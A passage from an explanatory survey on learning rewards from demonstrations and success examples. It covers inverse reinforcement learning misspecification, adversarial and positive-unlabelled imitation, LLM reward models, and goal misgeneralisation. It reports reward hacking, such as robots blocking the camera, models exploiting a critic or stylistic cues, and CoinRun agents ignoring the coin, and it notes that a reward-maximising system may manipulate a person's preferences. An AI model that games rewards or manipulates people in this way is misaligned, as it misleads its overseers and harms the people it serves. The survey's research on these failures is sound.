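They concluded that learning the biases helped, but that replacing an exact planning calculation with a neural network reduced performance by more than learning the biases improved it. Their figures support this for the demonstrators without random errors, for which the exact calculation scored between 87.5% and 98.9% whatever the bias. With random errors, its score sometimes fell below 10%, and its overall average was well below that of either learning method. So in these grids, random errors did more damage than systematic biases to a learner that ignored both.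 The experiment involved no real people, and each learner had 8,000 demonstrated policies.

Assuming near-rationality rules out the anti-rational cake eater but not the greedy pair, in which a person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do and so is perfectly rational, with zero regret. On its own, the assumption therefore favours the view that people want everything they do, which would mean the student wanted to miss the deadline. Shah and colleagues avoided this partly by restricting rewards to depend on the square but not on the action.

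In some applications the approximation is good enough. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 project inferred drivers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Most drivers probably choose routes fairly sensibly, but relying on the same assumption would be riskier for gambling or dieting.

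People can report their own mistakes. If someone says "I wish I hadn't eaten that", most listeners will conclude that she wasn't acting on her real preference. But speaking is also behaviour, so a planner that ignores the reward can produce the sentence as easily as the eating. The listener has to assume that her later statement is a better guide to her values than her decision to eat.

This is often reasonable, but it doesn't settle which of her statements to believe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change what people say about their values, and that people are partly unaware of their own biases. A trainer who relies on such statements needs a further rule, such as giving more weight to those made calmly and with full information.

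The assumptions also have to cover cases in which the system influences the person. Suppose it shows the woman an advertisement, and she then buys a cake. She may be rational and want cake after seeing advertisements, or her wants may be unchanged and the advertisement overrode them. Both explanations fit everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that maximises expected reward may have a reason to manipulate her even if it assigns the first explanation a low probability. It only has to find a new apparent want that is very easy to satisfy and does little harm by the standard of her old ones.

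### Preferences and beliefs

Many apparent mistakes come from false beliefs. Suppose someone who cares only about the average outcome pays £2 for a raffle ticket with a 1% chance of winning a prize. Their estimate of the chance, multiplied by the prize's value to them, must be at least £2. If they know the true chance, the prize must be worth at least £200 to them. If the prize is £100 in cash, they must believe the chance is at least 2%. An observer who sees only the purchase cannot tell which explanation is right.

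Economists usually resolve this by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this a strong assumption. Algorithms that learn a reward directly from recorded sequences of states and actions also make this assumption, even though they never estimate the probabilities explicitly.

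The alternative is to assume the reward and infer the beliefs. The survey gives the example of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, then inferred servers' beliefs about how serve direction affects their chances. They attribute the servers' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs. Tennis is well suited to studying beliefs because its rules specify the goal, but such cases are uncommon.

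In *Bayesian theory of mind*, a framework from cognitive science, an observer explains a person's action by what the person wants and what they believe, which may be false. *Rational inattention* models assume that gathering information has a cost. Hoiles and colleagues (2020) used one to test whether choices are consistent with maximising a reward minus this cost, and to estimate the reward and the cost. Such a model can explain why a shopper misses a better product on the next shelf without implying that the shopper disliked it. It still depends on the modeller's description of how people gather information. The survey also finds relatively little work on distinguishing people who cannot optimise from people who optimise using false beliefs.

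A person's false belief can even help the learner, if the learner knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole, with two rewards of different sizes in opposite directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so the learner gets no information about them. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can tell which reward is larger.

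### When a slightly wrong model is good enough

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters how much error a learner can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives precise conditions under which a wrong model is harmless. Let g be the person's real planner, f the planner that the learner assumes, and R* the true reward. The person behaves according to g(R*), and the learner finds a reward R_h that would produce the same behaviour under its own model, so that f(R_h) = g(R*). The wrong model is harmless if R_h is always equivalent to R*, either in the weak sense that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or in the strong sense that they rank all policies in the same order.

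| Model that the learner assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions are the most frequent in each state | Only a wrong value of β, the person's reliability |
| Optimal | None | None, and the ranking is not guaranteed even without errors |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition known | Only a wrong weight on unpredictability |

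The corridor shows the difference between the two columns. Pausing there for one step lowers the return by 0.09 at A and 0.1 at B. Suppose the operator is careful at A and careless at B, going right 90% of the time at A and 60% at B. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10 will infer that pausing lowers the return by 0.22 at A and 0.04 at B. Both numbers are wrong, but going right is still the best action in both places, so a robot that maximises the learned reward behaves correctly. But the learned reward ranks worse policies incorrectly. For a robot starting at A, one pause actually lowers the return by 0.09 wherever it happens, because the loss at B comes a step later and is discounted. Under the learned reward, a pause at A lowers the return about six times as much as a pause at B.

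If a learner assumes the operator is optimal and sees them pause at B even occasionally, it has to conclude that pausing there is as good as going on.

The Boltzmann model works even when people are often careless, but it fails when a systematic bias makes a worse action the most frequent one. If the woman would rather decline cake but manages it only one time in five, the learner will conclude that she prefers to eat it. Nobody can tell from her behaviour alone whether the action she takes most often is the best one for her. Assuming that it is best is another normative assumption, although a weaker one than near-perfect rationality.

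### Wrong discount factors and wrong environments

None of the three standard models is robust to errors in the discount factor or in the probabilities of moving between states, and both are hard to get right. Shah and colleagues note that people commonly prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but sometimes take the $100 once the 30 days have passed. No single discount factor produces this reversal, so any learner that assumes one has the wrong model of these people.

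Potential shaping causes the problem here, as it did with the patient and impatient operators. Suppose the corridor operator acts optimally with a discount factor of 0.89, but the learner assumes 0.9. The learner may infer a reward shaped by a potential of 12 at B. Entering G then gives 1 − 12 = −11, and each step spent at B gives −1.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at B forever totals −12, so going to G is better and the reward fits the recordings. With the correct factor of 0.89, staying totals about −10.9, so a robot that plans with that factor will stay at B and never reach the goal.

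A smaller error in the discount factor needs a larger potential to produce this failure, but behaviour places no limit on the potential, so Skalse and Abate's theorem holds for an error of any size. The theorem applies to any model of the planner whose predicted behaviour does not change under potential shaping. A corresponding result for wrong transition probabilities applies to any model whose predicted behaviour does not change when reward is redistributed over next states.

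In 2022, Skalse and Abate still expected that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct policies, but left the question open. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) addresses it by measuring how far apart two rewards are. The measure removes everything due to potential shaping and redistribution, rescales both rewards to the same size, and then compares them. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and it is at most 1. A reward that distinguishes between policies is at distance 1 from its own negative. Simply subtracting one reward from the other would be a poor measure, because rescaling a reward can change the numbers enormously without changing any decision, and two rewards close to zero can be numerically similar but rank all policies in opposite orders. By the paper's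 measure, very mild errors in the model of the demonstrator can still lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

These are again worst cases over all possible rewards, and a trainer who can justify a narrower class of rewards may avoid them. In the corridor with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, a reward of this shaped form fails only if the potential at B is above 11, which makes the reward for entering G lower than −10. A trainer who knows that every reward lies between −5 and 5 can rule out all such candidates. For the impatient operator, the threshold was only 1.25, so many failing candidates lie well inside that range.

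## Training a reward model on examples of success

Most trainers build a *success classifier* rather than work out the whole set of rewards that fit their data. The classifier is a neural network that takes in a situation and outputs the probability that it is a success. Trainers use this probability as the reward for the agent, the system learning the task. The classifier needs both successes and failures to learn from, but the operator supplies only successes, so the trainer has to find failures elsewhere. *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (Gupta, Li and Levine, 2021) describes the simplest solution, which is to label everything the agent does as a failure.

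They use a maze to illustrate what can go wrong. The agent must zigzag from the top left corner to the bottom right. The classifier can separate its two groups perfectly by giving a probability of 0 to every square the agent has visited, but then the agent gets no hint about which way to go. Engineers therefore often force the scores to vary smoothly from place to place. In the maze, this produces high scores on squares close to the goal but on the wrong side of a wall, and the agent gets stuck there.

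Gupta and colleagues' remedy, MURAL, makes the classifier less confident about unfamiliar places. To score a square, it refits the classifier twice, once with the square added to the data as a success and once as a failure. Suppose the classifier keeps a tally for each square, and the agent has visited this one eight times, with each visit counted as a failure. Adding a success gives success a probability of 1/9, while adding a failure gives failure a probability of 1. The score is the first number divided by the sum of the two, or 1/10. A square that the agent has never visited scores 1/2, which draws the agent towards new places. A neural network also generalises between similar squares, so its scores can guide the agent towards the goal. The exact calculation would have taken more than a month for a single agent, but an approximation ran about 400 times faster, and MURAL solved all the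 navigation and manipulation tasks in the paper's tests.

This helps the agent find the goal, but the labels are still wrong once it gets there. If the operator supplied eight examples of the goal square, the tally method initially scores that square 9/10. After 88 visits by the agent, each labelled a failure, the score falls to 9/98, or about 0.09.

### One round of adversarial imitation

The same flaw appears in *adversarial imitation*, where a classifier and an agent train against each other. Ho and Ermon introduced the best-known version in 2016. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, use a form of it that considers only states, not actions, and repeats four steps:

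1. The agent attempts the task, and the trainer stores the states it reaches.
2. The classifier D trains on a batch of the demonstrator's states, labelled 1, and a batch of the agent's states, labelled 0. Training increases the average of log D(s) over the demonstrator's states plus the average of log(1 − D(s)) over the agent's.
3. The agent receives a reward of −log(1 − D(s)) for each state s that it reached.
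4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the agent's policy to earn more of this reward.

With unlimited data, the best possible classifier is

D(s) = p_E(s) / (p_E(s) + p_A(s)),

where p_E(s) and p_A(s) are how often the demonstrator and the agent reach state s.

Suppose a robot is learning to lift a toy banana, the demonstrator always succeeds, and the classifier sees only whether the banana is in the air at the end. When the robot succeeds in 10% of its attempts, D for a lifted banana is 1/1.1, or 0.91, and the reward is 2.40. When it succeeds in 90%, D is 0.53 and the reward is 0.75. The lift is equally good in both cases, but the reward falls because more of the examples labelled "failure" are successful lifts.

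A failed lift still earns 0 in this example, so the robot keeps improving. If the classifier sees camera images, it can also use irrelevant details such as the lighting. Once the robot lifts as well as the demonstrator, only these details separate the robot's lifts from the demonstrator's, and a classifier that uses them can score all of the robot's successes close to 0.

If the classifier finds no such detail, training ends with D at 1/2 for every state that the robot and the demonstrator reach. The final reward is then constant on those states, and a constant reward fits any behaviour. Adversarial imitation gives the trainer a policy, but Xu and Denil note that it does not in general recover the true reward.

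### Treating the agent's behaviour as unlabelled

Xu and Denil propose treating the agent's attempts as *unlabelled data*, a mixture of successes and failures. They build on *positive-unlabelled learning*, a set of statistical methods for training classifiers without labelled failures.

Let η be the share of successes in the mixture. Write P for the known successes, U for the unlabelled attempts and N for the failures, which nobody has picked out. Let R¹(X) be the classifier's average error on a group X if everything in it were a success, and R⁰(X) its average error if everything in it were a failure. The trainer would like to minimise

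ηR¹(P) + (1 − η)R⁰(N),

but has no sample of N. Since U consists of successes and failures in the proportions η and 1 − η,

R⁰(U) = ηR⁰(P) + (1 − η)R⁰(N).

Rearranging this gives the missing term, (1 − η)R⁰(N) = R⁰(U) − ηR⁰(P). The trainer can therefore minimise

ηR¹(P) + R⁰(U) − ηR⁰(P),

which contains only the known successes and the unlabelled attempts.

For example, suppose 30% of the robot's attempts succeed, and a classifier accepts 90% of the demonstrations and 34% of the robot's attempts. If the robot's successes look like the demonstrator's, the classifier accepts 90% of them too, which is 27% of all attempts. The other 7% it accepts must be failures. It also rejects 10% of the successes, or 3% of all attempts, so its total error on the robot's attempts is 10%. Adversarial imitation would have counted all 34% as mistakes.

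A flexible network can make the estimated failure term negative by memorising the demonstrations. If it accepts all of them and rejects everything the robot does, the term is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, although a real error rate cannot be negative. Xu and Denil use a correction by Kiryo and colleagues (2017), in which the next training step pushes the term back up whenever it falls below zero, or below a small negative allowance.

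The derivation also assumes that the robot's successes look like the demonstrator's. If the robot finds a good grip that no demonstration shows, the formula counts lifts with that grip as failures.

### The success share

Xu and Denil's method requires someone to supply η, which the data do not determine, although they describe the method as needing no additional assumptions. If 30 of 100 attempts succeeded and 70 failed, the same attempts could also be described as 10 successes and 90 "failures", 20 of which look exactly like successes. The unlabelled data and the demonstrations would look the same under both descriptions, so collecting more of either cannot show which is right.

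The data do set an upper limit on the share of successes, because at most 30% of the attempts in this mixture can look like the demonstrations. A trainer could treat this limit as the true share by assuming that no failure looks like a success. But if, in another 10% of attempts, the robot hides the banana from the camera in a way that resembles a successful lift, the limit rises to 40% while the true share stays at 30%.

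Entering the wrong share of successes can ruin the classifier. Suppose the true share is 30% but the trainer enters 10%. A perfect classifier accepts all the demonstrations and 30% of the attempts, so the formula gives it an estimated error of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A classifier that rejects everything has an estimated error of only 0.1, so minimising the estimate favours rejecting everything. If the trainer enters 50% instead, a classifier can accept all the successes plus 20 failures in every 100 attempts, and the estimated error from accepting failures is still 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

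Xu and Denil observed both effects in a simulated lifting task. The classifier tended to label everything a failure when η was low and everything a success when it was high. An η of 0.5 worked best for both the classifier and the resulting policy. They could tell because they had known failures and the true reward to check against, which a trainer with only successes would lack. The right η also rises as the agent improves, but they kept it fixed during training and left a better treatment to future work.

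### Robot experiments with unlabelled behaviour

The experiments used a simulated two-legged walker and a simulated robot arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack one cube on another. The demonstrations came from a policy trained on the true reward, with 50 recordings each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. Each method was run five times.

On the walker, every method came close to the demonstrator. On lifting, ordinary adversarial imitation failed from the start unless the researchers distorted the classifier's input images to make memorisation harder. With these distortions, it learned more slowly than the positive-unlabelled version, which came close to the demonstrator. On stacking, the ordinary classifier began to overfit after 10 million steps. The positive-unlabelled version did much better, though it fell short of the best possible performance.

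Xu and Denil held out some demonstrations of lifting from training to see what the classifiers had learned. As training went on, the ordinary classifier still accepted the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer of the held-out ones. The positive-unlabelled classifier accepted every demonstration in both groups. This is good evidence that the ordinary classifier was memorising particular recordings.

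The correction can also be applied to a reward model trained on states with known rewards. Without it, agents found states where the model wrongly predicted a high reward. The walker held a walking pose without moving, and the stacking arm blocked the camera's view of the cubes. The corrected version treats the states with known rewards as positive examples of where the model is reliable, and the agent's own states as unlabelled. It then sets the reward to 0 wherever the model seems unreliable. On lifting and stacking, this produced better policies than using the reward models without the correction.

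*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to stored recordings, so the robot did not have to act during training. Its method, ORIL, trains a reward model to contrast demonstrations with unlabelled episodes, uses the model to score every recording, and then learns a policy from the scored recordings. ORIL trains the reward model on only half of the unlabelled episodes to keep it from memorising what it will later score.

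Each of their four robot-arm tasks had 8,000 episodes, about a quarter of them successful. They set aside 161 to 298 of the successes as demonstrations and left all the other episodes unlabelled, so treating every unlabelled episode as a failure would have mislabelled more than one in five. The table gives average returns on two of the tasks, where the robot earns 1 for each step in which the task is solved.

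| Method | Sliding a block | Stacking with a banana |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Copy all episodes | 103 | 210 |
| Reward 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward without the correction | 173 | 232 |
| Learned reward with the correction | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The third row shows how much treating every unlabelled episode as a failure hurts performance. With the correction, agents trained on the learned reward did better than both kinds of copying on all four tasks, but in the sliding task they still earned about a third less than agents trained on the true reward.

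Żołna and colleagues also tested the methods on nine simulated control tasks, some with only one or two demonstrations. ORIL was clearly best on five, about level with copying all episodes on three, and worse on one. Adding many poor episodes to the unlabelled data also hurt ORIL less. On a walking task, for example, its score stayed near 830, while the score from copying all episodes fell from 396 to 248.

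### Predicting success without a separate reward

Eysenbach and colleagues' method, *recursive classification of examples*, replaces the reward model with a classifier C(s, a) trained to predict whether taking action a in state s will lead to success later. The method trains the policy to choose the actions with the highest classifier scores.

This classifier compares pairs of states and actions that lead to success with pairs drawn from everything in the robot's recordings, including its successes. The second group stands for behaviour in general, so the labels are not wrong when the robot does well. If the successful pairs are weighted by the overall chance of success, the best classifier satisfies

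C(s, a) / (1 − C(s, a)) = the probability of future success after taking a in s.

For a robot that always succeeds, the ratio is 1 and C is 1/2. Adversarial imitation also ends with a score of 1/2, but here that score means the robot always succeeds.

Since success examples leave out the earlier actions, the method relies on its own prediction for the next step:

C(s, a)/(1 − C(s, a)) = (1 − γ) p(success | s) + γE[C(s′, a′)/(1 − C(s′, a′))],

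where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. In the corridor from A through B to G, suppose that the robot now remains in G after reaching it, that only G counts as success, and that γ is 0.9. The ratio at G is 1, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. For going right at B it is 0.9, and for going right at A it is 0.81. Training pushes C towards 1 on the success examples. On an ordinary move such as B to G, it pushes C towards the value that matches the next prediction, here 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. Repeated over many moves, this carries information about the goal back from the examples to the states that lead there.

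Success examples do not show how often the person was in each state, so Eysenbach and colleagues assume by default that the person visited states as often as the robot did in its recordings. In their example, a person tidies things onto a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly handles a shelf near the floor. Suppose 80% of the success examples show the high shelf and 20% show the low one, but the robot spends 10% of its time at the high shelf and 90% at the low one. The method divides each shelf's share of the examples by its share of the robot's time, which gives 0.8/0.1 = 8 for the high shelf and 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 for the low one. The high shelf is therefore estimated to be 36 times as likely to satisfy the person, even though the person may have used it more often only because they are tall.

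They propose planning for the worst case instead, in which the person's unknown visiting habits are as unfavourable to the robot as possible. They prove that the best policy then matches the distribution of successful states in the examples as closely as possible, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. The robot would use both shelves, roughly in the proportions shown in the examples. Such a policy still works if some examples are mislabelled, but it may pursue successes that are hard to reach when easier ones would do.

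Eysenbach and colleagues gave each method 200 success examples for each of seven manipulation tasks, and recursive classification did best on all seven. It learned to hammer a nail and to pick an object out of a bin, while the other methods, including those by Xu and Denil and by Żołna and colleagues, made no progress on either task. The comparison is somewhat unfair to those two methods, because their designers had trained them on whole recordings of behaviour and here they got only end states. In a task with camera images, recursive classification also learned to reach for objects whose sizes did not appear in the examples.

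The method failed when the researchers gave it full demonstrations instead of success examples, and it struggled with harder image-based tasks. They also report that the classifier's predictions are poorly calibrated. The policy may still be good, but a predicted 90% chance of success does not mean that the robot succeeds nine times in ten.

### Language models

Developers usually train a language model to copy demonstrations directly, through supervised fine-tuning. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) argued that demonstrations also contain implicit preferences, and that training a reward model on the demonstrations could improve the language model.

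Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, put this into practice with a loop much like adversarial imitation. The language model answers a prompt, and the reward model trains to score the demonstrator's answer above the model's own. Reinforcement learning then raises the language model's score, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. For a reward r(x, y) on answer y to prompt x, the best policy under this penalty is

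π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the starting model and β is the weight of the penalty. The reward that reproduces the demonstrator is therefore β log(p_E(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), plus any constant for each prompt. It measures how much more often the demonstrator gives an answer than the starting model does.

Correctness is only one cause of such a difference. Suppose a prompt has two equally correct answers, one with numbered steps and one without. If the demonstrator numbers the steps 80% of the time, the starting model does so 20% of the time, and β is 1, the numbered answer's reward is higher by log 16, or about 2.8.

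Zeng and colleagues first trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, using 10,000 summaries by a larger model as demonstrations. When the small model was only fine-tuned on these demonstrations, a GPT-4 judge preferred its summaries to the larger model's in 24% of cases. Training with the learned reward raised this to 33%. The larger model had been trained on human preferences, so preference data influenced the demonstrations even though the small model was not trained on any directly.

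They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on written dialogues. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test with a ten-point scale, rose from 5.37 to 6.60. They also tested the reward model on RewardBench, where it has to pick the better of two answers. Its average accuracy rose from 56% to 70%, but its accuracy on safety questions fell from 62% to 49%, about the same as guessing, possibly because a collection of helpful answers rarely shows when it is better to refuse.

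### Reward hacking by imitation of the author

A system engages in *reward hacking* when it earns a high reward without doing what its operators want. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, warn that training a reward model on another system's demonstrations makes this likely. In their experiments, GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, and the models being trained were much smaller. A classifier could distinguish GPT-4's responses from the smaller models' responses by verb choice or formatting, and reward those features.

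Their solution is to take both groups from the same model family. They fine-tune the small model on the demonstrations, then use its new answers as the positive examples and its answers from before fine-tuning as the negative ones. The fine-tuned model then writes several answers to each question, and the reward model picks one. GPT-4 judged the chosen answer better than the fine-tuned model's ordinary answer on 68% of harmlessness questions and 93% of helpfulness questions. The method did about as well as a reward model trained on preference comparisons, winning more often on harmlessness and losing more often on helpfulness. But GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, so its judgements may partly reflect a bias towards its own style. Fine-tuning also teaches the small model some of that style, so a reward model trained on answers from before and after fine-tuning rewards the style along with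 any gain in quality.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, change the labels. If the model's final answer matches the expert's, its reasoning also goes into the positive group. The negative group contains reasoning that reached a different answer and expert reasoning into which they inserted errors. Both groups therefore contain text in the model's style and the expert's. This removes much of the mislabelling in adversarial imitation, but it requires questions whose answers can be compared, and it labels bad reasoning as positive when that reasoning happens to reach the right answer.

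In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) call the classifier a critic. It compares the model's answer with the expert's and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. They added the tie because, as the model approaches the expert's level, a critic that must choose can only guess, and its random verdicts make training unstable. The table compares the results of both methods with fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The last column shows results from training with a program that checks answers.

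| Source | Task and model size | Fine-tuning | Learned reward | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanconi and colleagues | School mathematics, 7 billion | 70.1% | 85.8% | – |
| Fanconi and colleagues | Mixed science questions, 8 billion | 47.2% | 43.3% | – |
| Cai and colleagues | Number puzzles, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Cai and colleagues | Harder mathematics, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
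| Cai and colleagues | Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

Training with Fanconi and colleagues' learned reward beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and task, counting the best of three versions of the reward in each. The version that scores every word fragment was much less stable. In the school mathematics case above, it reached only 38.4%, far below fine-tuning. The learned reward also rose during training while accuracy did not, so a trainer who watched only the reward would have believed that the model was improving. The reward model was more dependable for judging finished answers. Using it to choose among 16 answers worked better than choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings.

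Cai and colleagues report another kind of reward hacking, in which the model cycled through a fixed set of tricks that fooled the critic, returning to old ones once the critic no longer detected them. To prevent this, they drew half of the critic's training examples from the model's past answers. Without those past answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the harder mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, no better than fine-tuning. Even with them, the rewards oscillated when the model wrote poems.

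They also found it hard to extract a stable set of standards from the critic, which may give high scores to very different answers at different points in training. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) makes the reward easier to inspect by having a language model write it as code that fits the expert's behaviour. *IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to detect reward hacking. An engineer can see from the code that a reward depends on the lighting or on numbered steps, but still has to know that the operator does not care about them.

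## Features that accompany success and get mistaken for the goal

Suppose a video game level can end in four ways, depending on whether the player reached the coin and whether they reached the right-hand end. A success rule specifies which of these endings count as successes, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. In every recorded success, the player did both. The table shows four of the rules that fit these recordings.

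| Coin reached | Right-hand end reached | In the recordings? | "Coin" | "End" | "Both" | "Either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Always | Success | Success | Success | Success |
| Yes | No | Never | Success | Failure | Failure | Success |
| No | Yes | Never | Failure | Success | Failure | Success |
| No | No | Never | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |

Four more rules fit the recordings. They match these four, except that they also count the last ending as a success. So 8 of the 16 rules survive, and a million more recordings of the same kind would not eliminate any of them. Counts and correlations do not help, because they describe only the one ending in the recordings, which every surviving rule counts as a success. A learner could assume that the recordings are a random sample of all successes and apply the size principle, but this would favour the rule "both", which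 is wrong if the operator wants only the coin.

Labelled failures in which the player neither takes the coin nor reaches the end rule out only the four rules outside the table. A success in which the player takes the coin and stops halfway rules out "end" and "both". To rule out "either", the learner needs a failure in which the player reaches the end without the coin.

To find out which rule is right, a trainer therefore needs to be told whether endings count as successes when the features don't occur together, or needs outside knowledge, such as knowing that the operator doesn't care where the player stops. The trainer can test which rule a trained system has learned by creating such endings and watching what the system does.

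### Agents that run past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game that researchers use to test how well agents cope with new levels. The agents started at the left of each level, dodged enemies and obstacles, and earned a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin, which in training always lay at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent still acts competently in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one that earned rewards in training.

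This experiment used reinforcement learning with the true reward, so the data were not positive-only. The result still applies to positive-only data because the agent's failures did not separate the two features. The agent always reached both the coin and the end or missed both, so all four rules in the table fit the data.

The success rate can hide the problem unless it is compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and its agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels with random coin positions, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. A player running to the right often hits the coin by accident, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding lava and monsters.

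How much variation an agent needs in training depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

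When several rules fit the training data, the network's own tendencies determine which one it learns. In another maze, the target in training was always a yellow diagonal line. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had identified the target equally well in training, so a different network might have chosen the line.

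A feature mistaken for the goal can also be a means to it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. The same mistake is easy to make with human demonstrations, since people usually spend most of a recording on the steps that lead to what they want.

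### Reward models that pass their tests

Developers usually test a reward model on examples held back from training. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that a model can do very well on this test and still guide an agent very badly. They trained reward models on comparisons between pairs of robot recordings, using 52,326 pairs for each of three simulated tasks and a known true reward to decide which recording in each pair was better. They then trained one set of agents on the learned reward and another on the true one.

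| Task | Held-out comparisons judged correctly | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The agents had not simply failed to learn, because in all three tasks they scored higher under the learned reward than the agents trained on the true reward did. In the feeding task, for example, they averaged 277, compared with 124 for the agents trained on the true reward.

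In nearly all the feeding robot's recordings, the spoon was in front of the person's face, where moving it towards the back of the head also brings it closer to the mouth. The reward model mistakenly learned the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth instead of the distance. Suppose the score is minus the number of centimetres left to go. A spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth scores −10 under either rule, and a spoon at the mouth scores 0. A spoon 20 cm past the mouth, behind the head, should score −20, but the signed rule gives it +20. The held-out comparisons came from the same source as the training data, so few of them could reveal the error.

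These were comparisons, which contain more information than successes alone. The lesson also applies to a reward model trained once on successes, because removing the worse recordings can only increase the number of rules that fit. It applies less well to a success classifier that is repeatedly retrained against the agent, because once the robot moved the spoon behind the head, those attempts would be added to the training data as failures.

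Chen, Toyer and Shkurti also used comparisons in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024). They call it *reward confusion* when a reward model relies on a feature that only correlates with the one that matters. In three of their six grid tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stands still. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water is a good sign that it has arrived, but an agent rewarded for still water can stop anywhere and collect the reward. In the other three tasks, the goal had its usual position or colour in 90% of the training layouts but could differ in the tests.

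On one of the water tasks, in which the agent must also avoid lava, standard preference learning averaged a return of 8.70 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.83. Chen and colleagues attribute this spread mainly to how many runs learned the spurious goal. So a trainer who gets a good result from a single run may just have been lucky.

### Cues that give away the demonstrator

Positive-only data add another source of error, because the labels in adversarial imitation record whether the demonstrator or the learner acted, not whether the task succeeded. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), some of whom later developed ORIL, studied this problem in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They collected 100 human demonstrations for each of several tasks with simulated robot arms, and trained the robots without any other information about success.

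A version of adversarial imitation scored about 165 out of 200 on a task in which a robot had to lift a red cube. Adding two irrelevant blocks, one blue and one green, cut its score to about 30. The *discriminator*, the network that distinguishes the demonstrator's behaviour from the robot's, had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of all 100 demonstrations. The robot could not change the blocks' starting positions, so it could not earn a high reward however well it lifted the cube.

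Two checks support this diagnosis. When the researchers started the robot's training attempts with blocks in positions copied from the demonstrations, performance improved a lot. In a check like Xu and Denil's, they also kept 25 demonstrations out of training, and the discriminator classified these as the robot's behaviour. This second check needs only more successes, and it works here because the spurious feature differs from one demonstration to the next. It would not have exposed the CoinRun agents' mistake, because new recordings from the same levels would also end at the right-hand side.

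The remedy is to give the discriminator images that contain no information about the task, such as the first ten frames of each recording, before the demonstrator or robot has done much. If the discriminator can distinguish the demonstrator's early frames from the robot's, it must be using something irrelevant, and training pushes it to stop. With this change, the score with the extra blocks rose to about 180. The method does not require a list of spurious features, but the trainer has to know that the early frames are irrelevant. The discriminator will learn not to use how the robot starts, even if the operator cares about it.

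*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes a similar mechanism and proposes a penalty meant to suppress spurious features. The penalty is based on invariance, the idea that a real cause keeps the same relationship to the label when circumstances change.

### Effects mistaken for causes

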